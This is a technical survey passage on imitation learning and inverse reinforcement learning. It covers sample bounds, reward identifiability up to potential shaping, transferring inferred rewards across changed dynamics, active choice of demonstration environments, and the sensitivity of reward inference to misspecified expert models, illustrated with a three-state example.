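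The average is over the learner's real visits, which are unknown until it acts. Chen and colleagues point out that a cautious learner collects little data outside the region it already models well, so its model may be poor in the states it would have to recover from after a disturbance. They therefore train a second policy to explore states where the model is uncertain but from which the main policy could probably still return to expert-like behaviour.

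### Errors that shrink with data

In Theorem 1 the learner already has the expert's exact occupancy and knows its own dynamics, so more data would not reduce the gap. More data can help when the expert and learner share an environment and the learner just doesn't know its dynamics. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study this case for tasks with a fixed number of steps and show how quickly the error disappears.

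In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy in the real environment and adds the result to its data. It then updates the reward to favour the expert over the policies tried so far. It keeps every transition model whose likelihood is close to the best, and chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted return under the current reward. This optimism leads the learner to parts of the environment where the models' predictions still differ.

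They scale rewards so that no trajectory earns more than 1, and assume that the class of candidate models contains the true dynamics. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return for every reward in the class, the algorithm needs a number of demonstrations of order

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\log N_R}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\log N_R}{\epsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class, and $N_R$ measures the size of that class. The number of interactions with the environment also grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, with a factor that depends on the complexity of the class of models. Apart from logarithms, neither number grows with the length of the task. The simulation lemma behaves differently: even after dividing by the largest possible return, its bound on the loss grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a fixed model error. More interaction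 reduces the model error itself, whereas a difference between the expert's and learner's environments remains.

Li and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations in the worst case, so the number their algorithm uses is within a factor of $\log N_R$ of optimal. When demonstrations are few, the number of interactions it needs is also close to optimal.

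Behavioural cloning can still need fewer demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic but the transitions are random, the number of demonstrations known to be sufficient grows as $1/\epsilon$ for cloning and $1/\epsilon^2$ for the matching method. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the transitions, which affects estimates of the expert's occupancy much more than estimates of its actions.

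A neural-network version was tested on three simulated walking and running tasks, with 64 expert trajectories for each. On Humanoid, the hardest task, its average return was 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 2,014 for the best competing method and 343 for behavioral cloning. It did slightly better than the best competing method on Hopper and slightly worse on Walker2d.

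## Recovering the reward and optimising it in another environment

A learner that matches an expert's state visits can reproduce the expert's accidents. If it knows the expert's dynamics $T^E$, it can instead use reward transfer: it infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the expert environment, then optimises that reward in its own environment. But many rewards explain the behaviour equally well, and they can lead to different policies when the dynamics change.

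### Every reward that fits a soft policy

Suppose $\pi$ is soft-optimal in an environment $M$ for an unknown reward $r(s,a)$, which may depend on the action, and let $V$ be its soft value. The formula for a soft-optimal policy gives $\beta\log\pi=Q-V$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and rearranging,

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

Someone who observes the expert for long enough knows $\pi$ and $T$, but not $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ could be anything. For every function $f$ on states, the reward

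$$r_f(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)f(s')$$

makes $\pi$ soft-optimal in $M$, and no other reward does.

To check this, put $r_f$ into the soft Bellman equations and guess that the soft value is $f$. Then $Q(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)$, and its log-sum-exp is

$$\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{f(s)/\beta}=f(s),$$

so the guess solves the equations. They have only one solution, so $f$ is the soft value, and the soft-optimal policy is $\exp((Q-f)/\beta)=\pi$.

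Counting the unknowns gives the same result. A reward has $|S||A|$ entries, but a policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers because its probabilities sum to 1 in each state. The remaining $|S|$ free numbers are the values of $f$.

The terms in $f$ are potential shaping. For a soft-optimal expert in a known environment, shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that a hard-optimal expert leaves more ambiguity.

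### Why equivalent rewards disagree elsewhere

The last term of $r_f$ contains the transition probabilities. If we infer $r_f$ in the expert environment and then use it in the learner environment, we can rewrite it as

$$r_f=\Big[\beta\log\pi^E(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T^L(s'\mid s,a)f(s')\Big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T^L-T^E\big](s'\mid s,a)\,f(s').$$

The expression in the first bracket alone would make the expert's policy soft-optimal for the learner. The remaining term acts as a bonus or penalty on each action. It depends on $f$, and the demonstrations contain no information about $f$.

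In the three-state example, $\gamma=1/2$ and $\beta=1$. The expert's accident rate is 0.2 and the learner's is 0. The expert takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ with probability 0.832. Let $F=f(s_1)-f(s_2)$. The bonus for $a_1$ in the learner environment is $0.1F$, so the learner's log-odds of $a_1$ are $1.6+0.1F$. Every reward in the table explains the expert's behaviour perfectly.

| $F$ | Reward for $a_1$ minus reward for $a_2$, in $s_0$ | Reward in $s_1$ minus reward in $s_2$ | Learner's probability of $a_1$ | Learner's true return |
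|---|---|---|---|---|
| −36 | 16.0 | −18 | 0.119 | −0.762 |
| −16 | 8.0 | −8 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 20 | −6.4 | 10 | 0.973 | 0.947 |

The row with $F=0$ gives the reward $\beta\log\pi^E$, the kind of reward that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour link to behavioural cloning. Its soft value is zero everywhere, so the dynamics don't affect the soft-optimal policy, and optimising this reward in another environment just copies the expert's actions.

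The row with $F=4$ uses the true reward, which depends only on the state. Optimising it gives the soft-optimal policy for the learner's environment and a probability of 0.881. In the earlier example with reversed controls, the policies optimised for the two rewards earn −0.762 and 0.762.

Other choices of $f$ can give any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some, as in the last row, earn more than the true reward does because they happen to make the learner less random. But nothing in the demonstrations favours $F=20$ over $F=-36$.

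Defining the shaping term on the actual next state, as $f(s)-\gamma f(s')$, instead of on an expectation under $T^E$ changes the form of the ambiguity but does not remove it. Such a term leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, a result that Cao and colleagues credit to Ng and colleagues. However, the true state reward and the reward $\beta\log\pi^E(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ have the same expected value for every action in the expert environment. In the learner environment, the former gives 0.881 and the latter gives 0.832, because the latter's shaping term cancels and leaves only $\beta\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$, which copies the expert.

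### Choosing one reward by convention

Belomestny and colleagues choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the state-action pairs the expert visits in the long run. This choice is unique because shaping by any nonzero function $f$ changes the reward by a term, $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')]$, whose root mean square over the same pairs is at least $1-\gamma$ times that of $f$.

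Their method first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. It then subtracts from $\beta\log\hat\pi$ the part that shaping can produce. This subtraction is an orthogonal projection, so it does not magnify errors in $\beta\log\hat\pi$. If the expert's soft $Q$-values have smoothness $b$ and the states are points in $q$ dimensions, the squared error of the estimated reward after $N$ observations falls as $N^{-2b/(2b+q)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is $N^{-2/3}$ when $b=q=2$. A lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the general rate. Because the projection requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution, their paper also gives a version that estimates the reward from the observed trajectory, with additional error terms.

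These guarantees apply to the canonical reward, which may differ from the expert's. Belomestny and colleagues say that their criterion selects a representative reward, but they don't claim that it removes the ambiguity. The three-state example has no unique long-run distribution because it has two absorbing states, but we can weight by the expert's discounted occupancy instead. The smallest reward under this weighting has $F\approx1.15$, and the learner takes $a_1$ with probability 0.847. This probability lies between those given by copying the expert and by the policy for the true reward, but only because small rewards happen to have a small $F$ in this example.

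### The case for state-only rewards

Restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity that a convention leaves. If the true reward depends only on the state, then $r_f(s,a)$ must be the same for every action. In the three-state example, this gives $1.6-0.4F=0$, so $F=4$.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds this restriction into an algorithm. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. As *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the classifier has the form

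$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{u(s,s')}}{e^{u(s,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad u(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

when the reward is restricted to states. Here $g$ is the estimated reward and $h$ absorbs the shaping. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the best the classifier can do is to output $1/2$ everywhere, which requires $u(s,s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. With deterministic transitions and $\beta=1$, the true reward and its soft value satisfy this equation, with $g=R$ and $h=V$. The learner can then discard $h$ and take $g$ to a new environment.

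The aim is to recover a "disentangled" reward. *ARM-IRL* (2025) restates the definition as a requirement that the inferred reward have the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. The 2017 paper reports that its rewards transferred well when the environment changed, whereas those from unmodified inverse reinforcement learning were brittle.

One of the argument's three limits is its assumption that the expert cares only about states. An expert who is indifferent between $s_1$ and $s_2$, but gets an extra 1.6 for the action $a_1$, also takes it with probability 0.832. That expert would act with the same probability in the learner environment, so copying would be correct there, and using the state-only reward would wrongly raise the probability to 0.881. The learner cannot distinguish the two experts from the demonstrations, so it needs some other reason to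 make this assumption.

Random transitions cause another difficulty. In the expert environment, $a_1$ sometimes leads to $s_1$ and sometimes to $s_2$, but $\log\pi(a_1\mid s_0)$ is the same either way. The equation for the classifier would therefore require $h(s_1)=h(s_2)$. But then $u$ would also be the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$, although the expert chooses them with different probabilities. So no state-only $g$ satisfies the equation exactly, even though the true reward is state-only.

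Finally, identification up to a constant, which is the result that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states, needs enough variety in what the actions do. Two functions $f$ that both give state-only rewards differ by a function $k$ whose expected next value is the same for every action:

$$\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,b)\big]k(s')=0\quad\text{for all }s,a,b.$$

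Constants always satisfy this. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when only constants satisfy it, that is, when the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities has rank $|S|-1$. In the three-state example, the actions differ only in $s_0$, so the rank is 1 instead of 2, and $R(s_0)$ remains unknown. This doesn't matter for our learner, who visits $s_0$ exactly once, but it would matter in an environment where some action led back to $s_0$.

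### Demonstrations from several environments

Suppose instead that we observe an expert with the same reward in two environments. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two must agree:

$$\beta\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+f_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_{T_1}[f_1(s')]=\beta\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+f_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_{T_2}[f_2(s')].$$

This is a linear system with $|S||A|$ equations and $2|S|$ unknowns, the values of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Adding a constant to the reward never changes a policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but it is hard to check in practice.

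In the three-state example, suppose we observe the soft-optimal expert both with an accident rate of 0.2 and with no accidents. Its log-odds for $a_1$ are 1.6 and 2. The two absorbing states work the same way in both environments, so $F$ is the same too. The extra reward for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ must therefore satisfy

$$1.6-0.4F=2-0.5F,$$

so $F=4$ and the extra reward is zero. We have found that the expert doesn't care about the action itself, without having to assume it.

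The rank condition nevertheless fails here, with rank 4 instead of 5, because $R(s_0)$ is still unknown. Transfer therefore doesn't require full identification. A change of reward leaves both experts' policies unchanged only if it is potential shaping in both environments. If every such change is also potential shaping in a third environment, any reward that explains the two experts gives the right soft-optimal policy there. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions for transfer without full identification.

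They show that the weaker goal is sometimes the only possible one. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather or customer demand, evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. We then can't identify the reward, however many experts we observe, because a bonus for sunny days, for example, doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that can't influence the weather. The missing information therefore does no harm in a new environment unless the agent there can influence the weather.

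Two experts in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward if their discount factors differ. Identification then requires the same rank condition as identifying a state-only reward from one expert. Restricting the reward to a few known features also makes identification easier.

### How different the environments must be

Even when the rank is full, the estimate becomes more sensitive to errors as the two environments become more similar. Suppose their accident rates are 0.2 and 0.19. The expert's log-odds are then 1.60 and 1.62, and with perfect data we would still find $F=4$. But an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate of $F$ by 2. With accident rates of 0.2 and 0, the same error changes it by 0.1.

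Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with principal angles. In each environment, the reward changes that leave optimal behaviour unchanged form a subspace of reward space. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

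Constant rewards belong to every such subspace, so the first angle is always zero. In their theorem for two experts, the second angle controls the error when the learner optimises the recovered reward in a new environment. A larger angle gives better transfer, so we want the two experts' environments to differ from each other. For a single expert, a complementary theorem shows that the learned reward transfers well if the largest angle between the source and target subspaces is small, so we want the expert's environment to resemble the learner's.

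In the three-state example, the second angle is also zero because $R(s_0)$ is unknown in both environments, and only the third angle is informative. It is 5.8 degrees when the accident rates are 0.2 and 0, and 0.3 degrees when they are 0.2 and 0.19.

### Choosing where to observe the expert

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues study how a learner should choose the environment for each demonstration. The learner has a fixed list of dynamics, such as different frictions or loads for a robot. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks one and receives $m$ trajectories from an expert who is soft-optimal under those dynamics. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$, and tasks have a fixed number of steps.

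Their measure of information is the Hessian of the optimal soft value, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The first derivatives are the expected features of the soft-optimal policy, so the Hessian measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the reward. Where the curvature is zero, behaviour doesn't respond, so no amount of data from that environment helps. This happens for potential shaping and for rewards in states the agent cannot reach.

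We can compute it for the three-state example. Let $D$ be the reward difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $c$ an extra reward for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$. At $\beta=1$ and accident rate $\varepsilon$, the log-odds of $a_1$ are $(1-\varepsilon)D+c$. If $p$ is the probability of $a_1$, the Hessian in $(D,c)$ is

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}(1-\varepsilon)^2&1-\varepsilon\\1-\varepsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

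It has rank 1, so one environment determines only one combination of $D$ and $c$, and two different accident rates are needed to determine both. An environment with $\varepsilon=1$, where the good state is out of reach, is also informative because the expert's choice depends only on $c$.

The algorithm first cycles through the list of environments until its estimate of $\theta$ is reliable. After that, it always picks the environment with the largest information gain, which compares the environment's Hessian with the sum of the Hessians from earlier rounds. The gain is large when behaviour in an environment depends on aspects of the reward that the learner has little data about. The current reward estimate is also most likely to fail in such environments, so the information gain bounds the loss from transfer.

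The guarantee covers the worst environment on the list and counts entropy-regularised return. If the first phase takes at most half of the rounds and $m$ is not too large, the loss is of order

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that the environments on the list can jointly reveal, and $d_\star$ is an effective dimension, which grows with the randomness of the transitions. The rate arises as it does in a single environment, because the loss is roughly quadratic in the error in $\theta$. The number of environments on the list affects the length of the first phase but not the rate. If the learner cycled through the list throughout, that number would replace $d_U$ in the bound.

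For an environment not on the list, there is an additional bias that depends on how strongly behaviour there responds to reward directions that no environment on the list reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this bias, but a list that reveals more of those directions can.

#### A wrong temperature

The learner must assume a temperature $\beta$, which may differ from the expert's actual temperature $\beta^E$. Since only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, the expert behaves exactly like one with temperature $\beta$ and reward $(\beta/\beta^E)\,r$, so the learner infers this rescaled reward. Villin and colleagues prove that, for moderate errors in the assumed temperature, all their transfer guarantees still hold with an extra term, which is at most proportional to $(\beta/\beta^E-1)^2$ and does not shrink with more data.

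The extra term matters only when we score the learner's policy by the true reward together with the wrong temperature. With enough data from suitable environments, the learner would still predict the expert's behaviour correctly under any dynamics, because its errors in reward and temperature cancel. The theory does not cover hard-optimal experts. A low temperature can approximate them, but it makes the constants in the bounds large.

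#### The experiments

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and a separate reward for every state-action pair. Villin and colleagues used an evolutionary search over principal angles to build four kinds of list, each containing ten deterministic environments. In the first kind, all the environments revealed the same information. In the second they were similar, and in the other two they were diverse, either uniformly or unevenly. Every method received 100 trajectories of 100 steps, one per round, from an expert with a temperature of 0.05. The first phase took a third of the rounds. The researchers then tested each result in 1,000 new environments with random transitions.

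The table shows the largest loss over these new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier adaptive method (environment design) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Robust imitation, one policy for all environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
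| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On the uniformly diverse lists, cycling through the environments did almost as well as actively selecting them, so variety mattered more than selection. Selection helped on the uneven lists, where some environments were redundant. On both kinds of list, behavioural cloning did better than inverse reinforcement learning from one environment. The ambiguity of the reward would lead us to expect this, because a reward recovered from one environment can transfer worse than a plain copy of the policy when the reward can be set freely for every state-action pair.

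The second set of experiments used lists of 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with rewards for waiting at three goals. Active choice from the start needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. When such a maze was open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward.

The first phase, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse in practice. Choosing all the environments in advance worked fairly well in the random environments but did worse than cycling in the mazes. All the tests used small environments where exact computation is possible, so they don't show whether the method would work with neural-network rewards.

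### A bound on the loss from reward transfer

Viano and colleagues analyse reward transfer when the learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics. The learner chooses some training environment $M^{\text{train}}$ and finds a state reward whose soft-optimal policy there visits each state as often as the expert did in $M^E$. It then computes the soft-optimal policy $\pi^{\text{tr}}$ for this reward in its own environment. Write $d(T,T')$ for the distance between two dynamics and $\pi_1$ for the policy learned by matching without mismatch. For a hard-optimal expert, their Theorem 6 gives

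$$\left|V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi^{\text{tr}}}\right|\le\frac{|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\{\gamma\,d(T^L,T^E)+\gamma\,d(T^{\text{train}},T^L)+\frac{2\kappa_{\text{train}}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{d(T^{\text{train}},T^L)}\right\}.$$

The constant $\kappa_{\text{train}}$ is the $\kappa$ of Lemma 1, computed from the inferred reward instead of the true one. If the learner uses a different policy for the inferred reward, such as a hard-optimal one, the braces contain a fourth term, the distance between that policy and $\pi^{\text{tr}}$.

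Each term comes from one step of the argument. The first is the difference between the best returns in the two environments, as in the bound for matching. In $M^{\text{train}}$, the matching policy has exactly the expert's return. Replacing that policy with $\pi^{\text{tr}}$ in $M^{\text{train}}$ lowers the return by at most the square-root term, by Lemma 1. Moving $\pi^{\text{tr}}$ to the learner environment lowers its return by at most the middle term, by the simulation lemma.

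If the learner trains in its own environment, the last two terms vanish and the bound reduces to the one for matching. If it trains in the expert's environment, the linear term doubles and the square-root term is added. The theorem's guarantee for reward transfer is therefore never better than the guarantee for matching.

This reflects the proof more than the method. In the three-state example with a hard-optimal expert, matching loses 0.4. A learner that trains in the expert environment must take $a_1$ every time to reproduce the expert's visits, so it infers that $s_1$ is better than $s_2$. It then takes $a_1$ every time in its own environment and loses nothing. The theorem cannot show this, because an exact match requires an infinite reward difference, which makes $\kappa_{\text{train}}$ infinite. More generally, the size of the mismatch no longer matters when the inferred reward is right,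 but the proof relies on the learner having reproduced the expert's visits in training and does not depend on whether the reward is right.

Viano and colleagues raise two practical objections to reward transfer. The learner needs access to several training environments, and it cannot tell which of them resembles the expert's. Every candidate that permits an exact match yields a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't help the learner choose among them.

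## When the learner has the wrong account of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner must make an assumption about how the expert turns rewards into actions. In the three-state example with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\beta=1$, the expert's log-odds of taking $a_1$ in $s_0$ are $(1-\varepsilon)D$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accident rate and $D$ is the reward in $s_1$ minus the reward in $s_2$. The soft-optimal expert has $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $D=2$, so its log-odds are 1.6 and it takes $a_1$ with probability 0.832. A learner that assumes its own accident rate of zero also applies to the expert infers $D=1.6$ from the same choices.

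If the learner computes the soft-optimal policy for this reward, still with $\varepsilon=0$, it gets 0.832 again. Because the fit is perfect, the error appears only when someone uses the reward elsewhere. With the correct accident rate, the inferred reward predicts a probability of 0.782. An agent using the inferred reward would also refuse to give up 1.8 in reward at the start to end up in $s_1$ instead of $s_2$, although the true difference in return is 2.

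In this example the wrong dynamics only shrink the reward, as a wrong temperature would. Other errors can change which policies look good.

### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a behavioural model as a function that assigns a policy to each reward. The expert follows a model $g$ and the learner assumes a model $f$. With unlimited data, the learner knows the expert's policy $g(R^*)$ exactly and picks some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The assumed model $f$ is robust to $g$ if four conditions hold:

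1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Condition 1 is the most important because it means that any reward the learner infers is equivalent to the true one. Condition 2 requires this equivalence when the learner's assumption is correct. Condition 3 ensures that the learner never observes behaviour that is impossible under its assumption.

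Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order of return. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank policies identically in a given environment exactly when potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution can turn one into the other. Rewards here may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, and redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps each action's expected reward the same.

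### What the soft-optimal model tolerates

If the learner assumes a soft-optimal expert, the inferred reward $R_h$ can always rank policies correctly only if the expert is in fact soft-optimal, though possibly at a different temperature. In a known environment, shaping and redistribution are the only changes of reward that leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged. If $R_h$ always ranks policies correctly, then, apart from shaping and redistribution, it equals $cR^*$ for some positive $c$. The expert's policy is therefore soft-optimal for $cR^*$ at the assumed temperature $\beta$, which makes it soft-optimal for $R^*$ at temperature $\beta/c$. This temperature may differ from $\beta$ and may even depend on the reward.

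The table compares this with the results for the other two common models.

| Model the learner assumes | Experts it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | Experts it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational at another temperature |
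| Soft-optimal | Those whose policy is soft-optimal for some reward with the right optimal policies | Soft-optimal at another temperature |

The hard-optimal model does worst because hard-optimal behaviour gives so little information about the reward. Except in trivial environments, rewards that rank policies differently can share the same optimal policies, so the model fails condition 2 for rankings even when it is correct.

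The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust to misspecification than the soft-optimal model because its most likely action is always optimal. A soft-optimal agent may prefer a worse action that leads to more choice later, so a learner that confuses the two models can misread the expert's preferences. In the earlier choice between an absorbing state $x$ with two equivalent actions and an absorbing state $y$ with one, let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, and let the reward in $x$ be 0.1 higher per step. A Boltzmann-rational expert goes to $x$ with log-odds $9\times0.1=0.9$. A learner that assumes a soft-optimal expert expects log-odds of $9(r_x-r_y+\log2)$, so it infers $r_x-r_y=0.1-\log2\approx-0.59$. It concludes that the expert prefers $y$ and goes to $x$ only for the choice of actions there. Every other reward that fits the behaviour gives the same wrong ranking.

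### Small errors in the dynamics or the discount factor

In 2023 Skalse and Abate showed that none of the three models tolerates wrong transition probabilities or a wrong discount factor, but they assumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) check this assumption, using the STARC distance to measure how wrong a reward is. It replaces each of the two rewards being compared with the smallest reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, rescales both to length 1, and takes half the Euclidean distance between them.

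The distance is 0 if two non-trivial rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance also limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose we switch from one policy to another whose return under $R_2$ is at least as high. The return we lose under $R_1$ is then at most

$$U\,w_1\,\mathrm{dist}(R_1,R_2),$$

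where $w_1$ is the gap between the best and worst returns possible under $R_1$, and $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies.

By this measure, their earlier guess was wrong. If the rewards are unrestricted, any error in the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. The same is true of errors in the discount factor in any environment where actions matter.

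The three-state example shows why the size of the error doesn't matter. The learner assumes that $a_1$ never fails, so it can add any penalty for a failure of $a_1$ without changing the behaviour it predicts. In the expert environment, $a_1$ fails a fifth of the time, so a penalty of 20 lowers its expected reward by 4, which is enough to make $a_2$ look better there. If $a_1$ failed only once in 500 attempts, a penalty of 2,000 would have the same effect.

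The threshold of 0.5 comes from pairs of opposite rewards that the learner cannot tell apart. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an expert who chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any rightward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, which also averages 1 when the expert chooses "right". Leftward moves have the opposite signs. The expert behaves identically under both reward functions on the slippery grid, but without slipping, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. The two reward functions are then at distance 1, so by the triangle inequality any single inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

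For the discount factor, suppose an agent can go from $s_0$ to $s_2$ directly or through $s_1$. Add $0.9x$ to the reward for moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and subtract $x$ from the reward for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$. These changes cancel when $\gamma=0.9$, but when $\gamma=0.89$ they make the route through $s_1$ worth $0.01x$ more, which can outweigh all the other rewards if $x$ is large.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. With no accidents, an expert with $D=0.1$ takes $a_1$ with probability 0.525, and one with $D=-0.1$ takes it with probability 0.475. These policies are easy to confuse in a small sample, but the distance between their rewards is 1. Confusing them matters little, since no two policies differ in return by more than 0.1 under either reward. The distance does not reflect this because it rescales every reward.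 Requiring rewards to have a certain size would not remove the problem, because shaping can account for most of it.

### Why these results are worst cases

The theorems cover every reward that fits, including rewards with enormous penalties for rare events. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of rewards is enough to violate their definition, even if the inference works for almost all others. They also give a probabilistic version, in which the inference succeeds with probability at least $1-p$ if the true reward belongs to some set of plausible rewards with probability $1-p$, the learner always chooses from that set, and the model is robust on it.

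Restricting the learner to state rewards can help a lot. In the three-state example, a learner with this restriction that assumes an accident rate $b<1$ multiplies the true $D$ by $0.8/(1-b)$, which changes the scale but never the ranking. But a state-only reward doesn't protect against large errors. If the expert's controls are the reverse of the learner's and the learner doesn't know this, it infers that the expert wants to reach $s_2$.

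The rewards that fit also always include a good one. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends a known result to several agents: for each reward compatible with the true problem, some reward compatible with the estimated problem is close to it. For a single soft-optimal expert, the theorem of Cao and colleagues gives such a reward directly, through a formula that turns any function on states into a reward that explains the expert's policy under the dynamics the learner assumes. If we choose the expert's true soft value $V$ as the function, the formula gives a reward $\hat r$ that differs from the true one by at most $\gamma\max_s|V(s)|$ times the L1 distance between the dynamics. In the three-state example, $\hat r$ keeps the true difference $D=2$ and adds a penalty of 0.4 for taking $a_1$ in $s_0$. The rewards that fit therefore include some that are nearly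 right and others that are badly wrong, and the demonstrations don't distinguish between them.

The learned policy can be good even if the reward is badly wrong. If the learner fits the expert's actions exactly, then optimises the inferred reward with the same assumed dynamics, discount factor and temperature, it recovers the expert's policy, whichever compatible reward it chose. By the simulation lemma, the return of this policy in the learner environment differs from the expert's return in the expert environment by at most an amount proportional to $d$. For learners that match state visits exactly, the bound of Viano and colleagues is also proportional to $d$ when the expert is hard-optimal.

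A small mismatch between the learner's account of the expert and the actual expert can ruin the inferred reward while barely reducing return. The danger comes from optimising that reward under different assumptions, or reading it as a description of what someone wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) draws the same distinction between imitation, where the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's intentions, and learning a person's preferences, where it must.

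### Experts who are not soft-optimal

A hard-optimal expert violates condition 3 because it never takes some actions, while a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing actions as merely unlikely. This usually works for imitation, but it loses the relative size of the rewards. Suppose an expert chooses between $A$ and $B$, worth 10 and 0, and separately between $C$ and $D$, worth 0.1 and 0. It always takes $A$ and $C$. A soft-optimal fit with reward differences capped at 4 assigns a difference of 4 to each choice. The learner then takes the better option 98.2% of the time in each, so it imitates the expert well. But if it later has to choose between getting $A$ with $D$ and getting $B$ with $C$, it is indifferent, although the first pair is worth 10 and the second 0.1.

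Random mistakes cause the same problem if their frequency doesn't depend on the stakes. If an expert picks the wrong option 10% of the time in both decisions, the learner infers a reward difference of $\log9\approx2.2$ in each.

A systematic bias can distort the inferred reward even when the expert is otherwise soft-optimal. Suppose an expert with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ chooses between a reward of 3 after one step and a reward of 5 after two. Its log-odds for the earlier reward are $1.5-1.25=0.25$. A learner that knows the earlier reward but assumes $\gamma=0.9$ infers that the later one is about 3.02 instead of 5, because it attributes the effect of the expert's steeper discounting to a smaller reward. People may also discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows, which no single $\gamma$ can describe.

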